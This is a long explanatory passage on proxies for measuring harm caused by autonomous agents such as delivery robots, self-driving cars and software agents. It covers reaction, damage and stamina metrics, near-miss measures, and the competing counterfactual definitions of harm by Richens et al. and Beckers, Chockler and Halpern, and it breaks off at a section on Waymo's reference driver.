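# Reaction, damage and stamina metrics as proxies for harm in autonomous agents

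## What a harm metric is

A harm metric is a quantity that people measure in place of harm when they build, test or regulate an autonomous agent. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving cars, and software that uses a language model to edit files or send messages. The term "agent" has no standard definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems.

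Harm means that a person or group ends up worse off. Engineers usually use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Even under this definition, no instrument measures harm directly. A force sensor gives newtons, a server log gives a list of deleted files, and a questionnaire gives a number from 0 to 10. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of harm itself.

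### Why an agent needs a number

A motion planner, the software that chooses a vehicle's path, compares many possible paths and keeps one. Unlike a human driver, who can weigh a hard stop against a collision by judgement, it needs a value for each path so that it can rank them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in 2022, supplied such a value by putting harm on a scale from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm.

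A harm metric contains a judgement that somebody made earlier, such as whose risk to count. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk of collision with each nearby road user at each moment of the next few seconds, adds the estimates into a single "risk cost", and looks for a path that keeps this cost low without losing too much time. They ran it on 683 simulated traffic scenarios, changing only whose risk went into the sum. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car pulled out ahead of another vehicle when the sum included only its own risk, and waited when the sum included everyone's. Over all the scenarios, counting everyone's risk raised the car's own risk cost by 7% to 9% and lowered that of the other road users by 8% to 22%. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car,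 so these percentages may not carry over to real traffic.

Software agents are partly different, because a language model can assess a harm in words, much as a person does. But anyone comparing the safety of two models over thousands of runs still needs to count something.

### From harm to recorded signal

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI should borrow methods from the social sciences, which have long measured contested ideas such as democracy. They separate four levels: the broad idea with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. To measure harm, somebody narrows the idea to a definition, picks a proxy that fits it, and sets up an instrument or reporting procedure to record a signal. The definition excludes some harms, the proxy doesn't change in some cases where the defined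 harm occurs, and the instrument or procedure misses some of the cases where the proxy does change.

A collision in Tallinn shows all of these losses. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light and a city bus braked hard, according to the bus company's account in Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026). The robot hit the bus but no people. Passengers fell inside the bus, and the company put the number of injured at up to nine.

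Little of this was recorded at the time, as ERR News reported in *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said they did, and the bus resumed its route. A passenger later complained about their health. Starship Technologies, which makes the robot, considered the situation clear because the bus had left and the company had detected no police or rescue vehicles. Estonia's accident register listed no delivery-robot accidents with casualties that week, and the official in charge of road safety warned that some incidents may never be reported to the police.

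Ambulance requests and the presence of rescue vehicles are both proxies for injury, and both were zero in this case. A force sensor on the robot would have been little better, because it would have registered the knock against the bus but not the falls inside. A definition of harm limited to bodily injury would also leave out the driver, who was too upset to finish the shift.

### Reaction, damage and stamina

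The proxies in use fall roughly into three kinds:

- A **reaction metric** measures how soon or how strongly an agent or a person responds to an event. Braking delay and reported pain are examples.
- A **damage metric** measures the loss that an event causes, such as the probability of an injury, a repair bill or a severity score.
- A **stamina metric** measures the capacity left to absorb strain or keep working. It may concern a person's fatigue or a machine's wear and battery charge.

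The names reaction, damage and stamina are used here to sort metrics, and no standard uses the three together. They appear side by side as numbers in game rules. In one rulebook, Steel Compendium's *Stamina*, stamina combines physical vitality with energy for dodging, so a character can lose it without being wounded.

Suppose a delivery robot brakes late and bumps a pedestrian who has been on their feet all day. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit over a similar case, in which a woman says that a robot repeatedly struck and injured her. In our example, the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace, when the pedestrian steps out two metres ahead. If it can slow by 1.25 metres per second each second, it needs 0.9 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within about 0.73 seconds. It starts after one second, with half a metre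 to go, and hits the pedestrian's shin at 1.0 metre per second.

The reaction metric here is the one-second delay. It is easy to log, and it distinguishes this robot from one that would have stopped in time. But the same delay would have caused no harm if the pedestrian had stepped out three metres ahead.

For a damage metric, the tester needs to know what a blow at that speed does to a leg. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies and converted the measured forces into probabilities of injury. For the adult dummy, the probability of a broken shin bone was 7.7% at 1.0 metre per second, 14.9% at 1.5 and 33.2% at 3.1. By these figures, the pedestrian had a 7.7% chance of a fracture with the late braking and would have had roughly twice that with none. The robot in the adult tests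 weighed 133 kilograms including a dummy passenger, so the figures may overstate the harm a small delivery robot does. The dummy it hit had the build of an average man, and the researchers note that fractures are considerably more likely in people over 70.

The fracture figure does not cover a fall. In one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell, the head reading implied a better than even chance of serious injury. But as Paez-Granados and Billard acknowledge, a dummy cannot show which people would have kept their balance. This pedestrian has had a long day, and fatigue appears to worsen balance. *The Effect of Standing Mats on Biomechanical Characteristics of Lower Limbs* found that prolonged standing raised healthy young people's ratings of their own exertion and worsened their balance. In a review of research on older people, *Consequences of lower extremity and trunk muscle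 fatigue on balance*, six of seven studies found a significant effect of muscle fatigue on balance. A stamina metric would therefore mark this pedestrian as more likely to fall. This is an inference, since measuring how steadily a tired person stands does not directly measure how they would respond to a bump.

| Metric in the example | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction: the robot's braking delay | One second between the pedestrian's step and the start of braking | The force of the contact, and whether there was any contact |
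| Reaction: the pedestrian's reported pain | How much the bump hurt, by their own estimate | Injuries that do not hurt yet, and pain that they keep to themselves |
| Damage: probability of a broken shin bone | 7.7%, for a man of average build | The fall, the fright, lost wages, the pedestrian's age |
| Stamina: exertion rating or body sway | How much reserve the pedestrian had before the bump | The collision itself, and whether the reserve was enough |

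### Severity, probability and risk

The 7.7% in the example is a probability. The broken bone concerns severity, which is how bad a harmful event is if it happens. Risk combines the two, usually as the probability of the event multiplied by its expected severity. ISO/IEC divide the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the robot, these are how often pedestrians cross its path, how often it brakes late, and whether the person can step aside or stay upright. The pedestrian's stamina is part of the third factor.

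Severity is also separate from the kind of harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for software agents, gives the example that a privacy harm may be a draft that someone can still withdraw or a disclosure to outsiders that nobody can take back. Similarly, the risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product safety office, describes European guidelines that sort injuries into four categories of severity, based partly on whether and how far the injured person can recover.

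Multiplying the two parts gives a single convenient figure, at a price. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score a software agent's safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where a violation is a breach of a set rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and its severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Take one agent that breaks a rule in 40 tasks out of 100, always at low severity, and another that does so in 10 out of 100, always at high severity. Both score 0.9. The first is a nuisance, while the second may be wiping a database every tenth task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure frequency and severity separately as well, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability average, on the ground that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and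 does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Their product does not fully escape the problem, because it would give that agent 0.99.

### Before and after harm

Testers can measure harm after it has happened, by counting injuries, or before, by counting events that might have caused injuries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly distinguishes an "AI incident", which has caused actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which could cause harm.

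Injuries are closer to what people care about, but they are rare. Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026) reported that, after the Tallinn collision, Starship said its robots had safely passed the same crossing more than 4,000 times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by a standard statistical rule of thumb, 4,000 passes without an accident are still compatible with a rate of about one accident per 1,300 passes.

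Traffic researchers have long counted near misses for this reason. A common measure is time to collision, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time left until two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. When the pedestrian in the example stepped out, the time to collision was 1.33 seconds. Another measure is hard braking. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared braking data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. They observed hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had crash reports. Segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after adjustment for road type and other features.

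The number of crashes implied by a given amount of hard braking is much less certain. In Li and colleagues' model, the coefficient linking braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Time to collision has the same weakness. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that researchers agree very low values are dangerous but have no agreed threshold between about 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, where the example falls, and that a great many such encounters end safely. The paper concludes that near-miss measures can rank situations by severity but cannot give the absolute risk. Hard braking can also cause harm directly. In the Tallinn case, it threw the passengers to the floor, though traffic data would log it as a near miss.

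### Three uses of a metric

People use harm metrics to compare systems, set limits and train agents, and each use has stricter requirements for the metric than the one before.

A metric used to compare systems only has to rank them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used their metric to compare 15 models on two sets of tasks, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A near-miss count may be good enough for ranking systems.

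A limit needs a figure that is meaningful on its own. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the speed at impact below 1.5 metres per second, or covering the robot in absorbent material, would keep the risk of serious injury under 5%. The medical scale they used counts a broken shin bone as a moderate injury, and its probability at 1.5 metres per second was 14.9%. A regulator concerned about fractures would therefore need to set a lower speed limit based on the same tests.

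Training is the most demanding use of a harm metric, because the agent needs a value for everything it might do, including at the many moments when nothing goes wrong. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving agent whose risk signal is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, at each step of the planned path. The harm estimate ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the speed of the collision. The formula gives separate risks for the car and the other road user. The agent has no reason to avoid any harm that such a formula leaves out, which makes the metric vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.

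People also reuse metrics for new purposes, and a metric's meaning can change when they do. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of work that connects near-miss measures to vehicle control, found that the research fields share very little vocabulary. An engineer can easily take a number that someone else designed for ranking junctions and use it as a control target.

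The decisions depend on one another, so their order matters. The first is how to define harm, because nobody can judge a proxy without knowing what it stands for. The next is which reaction, damage or stamina metric to use and which instrument will record it. Software agents leave no physical injuries to measure, so someone also has to score the severity of what the agent did and decide how to add up the scores. It is reasonable to train or limit an agent with the result only after checking that it tracks harm, which is the question of validity. Someone then has to keep checking whether the metric is being gamed or misread.

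## Choosing a definition of harm

The ISO/IEC definition of harm lists the losses that count but does not specify what to compare an outcome with. Comparing it with the past does not work, because a patient taking a drug for a progressive disease may be sicker this month than last but still better off than without the drug.

Under the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, an action harms a person if and only if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe this as the most widely accepted definition. In the earlier example, if the delivery robot braked late and broke the pedestrian's shin, the late braking harmed the pedestrian, who would have been unhurt had the robot braked in time.

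Other accounts define harm without this comparison. One counts an action as harmful if it causes a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disability or death. But a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot has surely harmed the winner, even though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. Another account treats harm as the loss of some good, whatever the cause. Richens and colleagues object that this account cannot distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by the disease, and anyone assessing an agent needs that distinction.

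### Pre-emption and omission

The comparative account gives the wrong answer in cases of pre-emption, where one threat causes a harm that a second would otherwise have caused. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

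*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar case in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels camped nearby were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems plain that the drone harmed them.

The account also counts too much as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the account Batman has harmed him, although most people would say Batman only failed to benefit him. This is called the problem of omission, and it matters for machines because a machine could nearly always have done something more for somebody.

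Bradley thought both problems very serious and saw no better account. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and concludes that other, better-behaved notions should replace it. Regulators can't easily follow this advice because their texts already use the word. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times. The two formal definitions discussed below keep the concept and are meant to repair it by stating the causal assumptions behind each judgement.

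### Structural causal models

Both definitions use structural causal models. A structural causal model has a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. Background factors, each with a probability distribution, represent everything the model leaves unexplained. Once their values are set, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

A model of the delivery robot might use one equation to compute the speed at impact from the braking delay and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. A second equation would use that speed and the bone's strength, which is a background factor, to compute whether the shin breaks.

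Such a model answers a "what if" question in three steps:

1. Use what happened to narrow down the background factors. If the shin broke at 1.0 metre per second, the bone was probably not one of the strongest.
2. Replace the action with the alternative, for example by setting the braking delay to 0.7 seconds instead of one second.
3. Compute everything else again with the same background factors. The robot now stops five centimetres short, and the bone stays whole.

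Because the background factors stay the same, the comparison is between two courses of events for the same pedestrian, not between that pedestrian and an average one.

### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues use these models to turn the comparative account into a number. The harm of an action, given what happened, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

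where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have occurred instead. The terms are as follows:

- **a** is the action that the agent took, and **ā** is the default action with which to compare it.
- **x** is the context, meaning the relevant facts that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history.
- **y** is the outcome that occurred.
- **U** is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person affected.
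- **P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y)** is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what happened. It comes from the three steps above.
- **max{0, …}** keeps the difference if the person would have done better under the default and sets it to zero if they would have done worse. Possible gains therefore cannot cancel possible losses.

An agent can estimate an action's harm before acting by averaging h over the action's possible outcomes. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so two actions with the same gain can differ greatly in expected harm.

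Comparing an action with a default action separates harmless omissions from harmful ones. If the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, he does Robin no harm by keeping them, because his action matches the default. If Robin had paid a shop for the clubs, the default would be for the clerk to hand them over, so a clerk who kept them would harm him.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by letting the modeller block some of the causal routes from action to outcome. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Alice's theft leaves Bob no worse off overall. If the modeller blocks the route through Eve's decision and assumes that Eve does not rob Bob, as in fact she did not, the formula gives the direct harm of Alice's theft.

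Richens and colleagues do not think one setting suits every case. A thief who steals one dollar, and so prevents another thief from taking two, has harmed the victim, so they use the direct harm. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably has not harmed him, so they use the total harm. The two cases have the same causal structure, so the choice between the measures depends on the modeller's moral judgement, as does the choice of default.

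### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but they say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

The model has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment.

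A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but the death is no evidence about robustness, so the probability that the patient would have survived untreated is still 0.5. The harm to this patient is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which means that treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been both resistant and not robust. This patient would also have died untreated, so treatment 1 harms nobody.

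| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Treatment 2 saves ten more people than treatment 1 and kills ten who would have lived.

### Why outcomes do not determine the harm rate

A clinical trial could not have produced this table, because each patient is either treated or untreated. Researchers would observe 80% survival in the treated group and 50% in the untreated group, but they could not tell which of the treated patients who died would have lived without treatment.

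If there are k such patients out of 100, then 50 − k survive either way, because 50 would survive untreated. Since 80 survive with treatment, the treatment saves 80 − (50 − k) = 30 + k. The remaining 20 − k die either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so k can be anything from 0 to 20, and every value in that range fits the trial equally well. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range for k.

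The value of k has to come from knowledge of how the treatments work. For treatment 1, k is zero on the assumption that the treatment does nothing when it fails to cure. For treatment 2, k is ten on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients, and if only frail patients had it, treatment 2 would harm nobody. Anyone who doubts the independence assumption therefore has good reason to doubt the 10% figure.

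Suppose a city's injury rate falls after self-driving cars arrive. The fall gives the net effect, but it doesn't show how many people were injured who would otherwise have been safe.

Richens and colleagues suggest two ways to manage without a full model. The first is to use the largest harm rate that the outcomes allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the smaller of the share who would survive under the default and the share who die under the action. Here those shares are 50% and 20%, so both treatments would score 20%. This upper limit is cautious, but it loses the distinction that the definition was meant to capture.

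The second is simulation. In a driving simulator, the tester controls the background factors and can run the same scene twice, changing only the car's action. This shows the counterfactual directly, but only for simulated people, who may not behave as real people do.

Statisticians disagree about whether k should affect decisions. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, revised 2026) reviews a recent dispute about this in precision medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient if treatment improves the average outcome. Under this rule, the two treatments are equally good. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors also to weigh the probability of benefit against the probability of harm, in the spirit of "first, do no harm". As Beckers and colleagues point out, Mueller and Pearl in effect use the absence of treatment as the default,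 as Richens and colleagues do.

### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues reject this choice of default, and they define harm differently. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard for the situation. As they set it out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility.
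- **H2:** There is an alternative action such that doing what the agent did, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

H2 uses contrastive causation, in which one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. H2 uses a broader test, developed by Halpern, that lets the modeller keep some facts as they actually were while changing the action.

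This solves the problem of pre-emption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but still hold fixed that the cannonball does not kill him, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

H1 deals with omission. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his utility without them is not below the default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him by keeping the clubs.

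To measure the amount of harm, *Quantifying Harm* uses the formula

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) the utility of the better outcome in H2, and d the default utility. If several alternatives pass the causal test, the one that gives the largest harm counts.

The paper illustrates the formula with a restaurant bill of $100, in a place where diners usually tip 20%. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the default is 0.20. A diner with only $5 in cash, and no other way to tip, leaves $1. The harm is min(0.20, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. The other $15 of the usual tip does not count as harm, because the diner could not have paid it. A diner with $30 who leaves $20 does no harm, because the formula does not count a tip below the maximum possible as harm if it meets the default.

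For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of a cured patient and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%.

The first figure comes from the 20% who die after treatment 1. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, the share without the allergy, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 had no effect on these patients, so it did not cause their deaths.

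All of the deaths after treatment 2 count as harm, because the treatment killed these patients before the disease could. Treatment 1 would have prevented the deaths of 16% of all patients. The remaining 4% would have died of the disease anyway, and their deaths count only under the broader test of causation. Under the but-for test, both treatments would score 16%, so the entire difference between them under this definition comes from how it handles pre-emption.

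### The car and the fence

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* applies the definition to a self-driving car on a highway. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. It could alert Bob, the driver, but its rules allow ten seconds for a driver to react, so it steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. His injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. Bob says the car harmed him and that he could have swerved around the obstacle if he had been warned.

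Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle. The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, to steer into the fence or to do nothing. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds because his utility of 0.5 is less than the default of 1. H2 holds because Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered, with the fact that it did not hit the vehicle held fixed. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him.

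This result seems hard on a car that chose the better of its two options. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a third condition for what they call strict harm:

- **H3:** The alternative would not really have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

Doing nothing would have led to a worse outcome, so the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob's model includes a third option, alerting him. If he is right about his driving, this would have left him unhurt, and the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options to include and whether Bob drives as well as he claims, but it does not settle who is right.

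The formula of Richens and colleagues produces the same disagreement, because its result depends on the choice of default. If the default is doing nothing, the harm is max{0, 0 − 0.5} = 0 and the car has benefited Bob by 0.5. If the default is a warning that would have worked, the harm is 0.5.

H3 matters more than *Quantifying Harm* suggests. The paper leaves it out of the numerical definition on the ground that it rarely plays a role. Without H3, steering into the fence in the manufacturer's model has a harm of min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing has a harm of min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, because hitting the fence was the best outcome the car could have achieved. The two options score the same, although doing nothing leaves Bob with much worse injuries, so a planner that minimised this number would not favour steering away from the stationary vehicle. With H3 restored, steering scores 0 and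 doing nothing scores 0.5, which is the right order.

### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues have three main objections to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. It uses only but-for causation, it compares an action with one alternative at a time, and its default for the two treatments is no treatment. With that default, a doctor who treated no one would cause no harm, and leaving patients untreated would look better than giving them treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues consider this contrary to medical practice.

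The last complaint is fair if the agent's only aim is to minimise harm, but Richens and colleagues want it to weigh harm against benefit. Of every 100 people treated, Treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills ten who would have lived, so it is better than doing nothing unless causing one death outweighs preventing four.

A related complaint is that the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, like the control group in a trial, and carries no moral approval. Someone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug, and the harm then appears. This is a good answer, but it leaves the choice of default to the analyst.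 Beckers and colleagues make the same point about switching off causal routes, which lets a modeller tailor the result unless there are principles for choosing which routes to switch off.

Conversely, Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. In their main example, a soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he does not. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. A rescue would have failed, so the officer's choice made no difference. But the broader test of causation allows the modeller to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The rescue then succeeds, so the officer harmed the soldier according to H1 and H2. H3 does not rule this out, since the soldier would have been no worse off with a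 rescue attempt.

They also describe a case in which the definition misses a harm. A thief takes money from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for Bob gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with as much money as he had before the theft. If that amount is the default, H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

They object that the 16% harm rate for treatment 1 comes from comparing it with the best option for each patient. Doctors would usually say that a drug is less effective than another for some patients, and would call it harmful only if it did worse than no drug. The 16% also depends on which other treatments exist. If somebody invented one that saved everyone, treatment 1's harm rate would rise to 20%, even though its effect on patients hadn't changed.

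Finally, the rival definition can be hard to compute, because it requires a search through the alternative actions and the sets of facts that one might hold fixed. The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* proves that the general problem is intractable, meaning that computing time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. It predicts that real cases will involve few variables or have symmetries that make them easier. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions.

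The first definition suits questions about what an agent added to the situation, such as whether a delivery robot made a crossing more dangerous. The second is better for assigning responsibility when several threats are present, or when comparing the agent's action with the default would hide a better option it had.

### What the baseline decides

The baseline is the default action or default utility that the analyst compares the outcome with. The choice of baseline greatly affects the amount of harm counted, as the two treatments show. The table below uses the same three background factors. The first three rows apply the formula of Richens and colleagues with different default actions, and the last applies the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Each number is how many of 100 patients the doctor would harm by giving them all the option at the top of the column.

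| Baseline | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Default action: treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Default action: treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Default utility: being cured | 46 | 16 | 20 |

The patients and their deaths are the same in every row. Treatment 2 is the most harmful option in the first row and harmless in the third, while withholding treatment goes from harmless to the most harmful option by far.

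A baseline often expresses what somebody had a duty to do. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If the guidelines required treatment 1, the doctor's failure to give it has a harm of 0.6, the probability that it would have saved this patient. If a passing stranger with no duty of care did not treat the patient, the baseline is no treatment and the harm is zero.

The choice of default can also reverse a decision. *Quantifying Harm* gives an example in which medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, medication harms nearly every patient and surgery harms only the few who die, so surgery does less expected harm. If the patient is used to life on medication, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. Medication then harms nobody, and surgery is more harmful.

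Disputes about autonomous systems are often about which baseline to use. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a hypothetical system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it with other results under the same policy, which it considers the best available. The natural baseline for the robot in Tallinn that entered a crossing on red is a robot that waits. A city deciding whether to allow such robots at all might instead compare them with bicycle couriers.

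Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which options the model includes. Suppose a rescuer pulls a drowning woman out of a river and breaks her arm. Whether the rescuer harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the options or the default, and Richens and colleagues give none for choosing the default action. Anyone who reports a harm rate should therefore state which options and default they used.

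### Inferring an agent's view of harm from its behaviour

A tester may also want to know how much harm an agent expects to cause, because an agent that knowingly accepts harm needs a different fix from one that misjudges the effects of its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can learn about these expectations from the agent's choices and their results.

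They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chooses whatever this model predicts to be best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. These assumptions favour the observer, but they still leave the agent's model partly unknown.

One of their examples is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, when blood pressure also affects the result. They construct two causal models that imply exactly the same records of treatment, blood pressure and recovery. If every patient also takes a second drug that sets blood pressure to a given level, 20% do well with treatment A and 80% with treatment B under the first model, compared with 80% and 40% under the second. The agent would choose B under the first model and A under the second,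 and nothing in its past behaviour shows which model it has.

Beliefs about harm, like harm rates, are uncertain because they concern what would have happened to the same person under another action. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded agent's behaviour limits how much harm it can expect from a decision, but does not determine the amount. An agent that correctly predicts 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it could believe that the treatment harms nobody, or that it harms 20% of patients. If the agent only maximises survival, it will treat everyone in either case.

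The result is stronger for fairness. One common test of fairness is whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, such as a different gender or race. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour is always compatible with it believing that its decisions pass this test, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair.

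An observer can infer even less if the agent's predictions are only roughly correct, or if its goal only correlates with the one the observer has recorded. The observer can infer more after watching the agent in several environments or learning something about the structure of its model. Bellot and colleagues take this as a reason to design agents with known world models, or to find ways of inferring the models that agents have learned. Without knowing the agent's model, an observer can use a log of its choices to rule out some beliefs about harm, but not to show that the agent regards its actions as harmless.

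## Measuring reactions: response time and pain

Both definitions of harm in the last section require a tester to compare what happened with something that did not happen. A reaction is much easier to record. A car's log shows when the brakes came on, and a person can press a button when pressure starts to hurt. Both reactions are proxies for harm because late braking may lead to a collision, and pressure that keeps rising after it becomes painful may cause an injury.

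### Response time and time to collision

Response time is the interval between the first sign of a hazard and the start of an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. For a human driver, it usually includes the time it takes to move a foot to the brake pedal. Time to collision, the near-miss measure described earlier, is the time available for the whole manoeuvre:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed,

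where the closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks.

Suppose a car is travelling through a city at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 26 metres ahead. The time to collision is 1.87 seconds. Under hard braking of 8.3 m/s², the car needs 11.6 metres to stop, plus 6.9 metres for every half second that passes before the brakes are on. The table assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

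| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Stops half a metre short |
| 1.25 s | 17.4 m | 25 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 37 km/h |
| 1.75 s | 24.3 m | 46 km/h |

An extra half second of reaction time turns a safe stop into an impact at 37 km/h, with more than half of the car's original kinetic energy left. The first quarter second of delay adds the most to the impact speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

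According to *REACT* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), time to collision is the most common time-based measure of risk on the road because it is simple and quick to compute. But it assumes that nobody changes speed, which can hide danger. If one car follows five metres behind another and both are travelling at 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not shrinking, but the second driver would have almost no time to respond if the first one braked.

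The disagreement about which values are dangerous also affects the design of emergency manoeuvres. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list models of emergency steering that start to swerve at 0.75 seconds, 2.5 seconds and, with a two-dimensional version of the measure, 5 seconds.

### Waymo's reference driver

A response time of 1.5 seconds means little without a baseline, so the tester first has to decide how quickly a good driver would have responded in the same situation.

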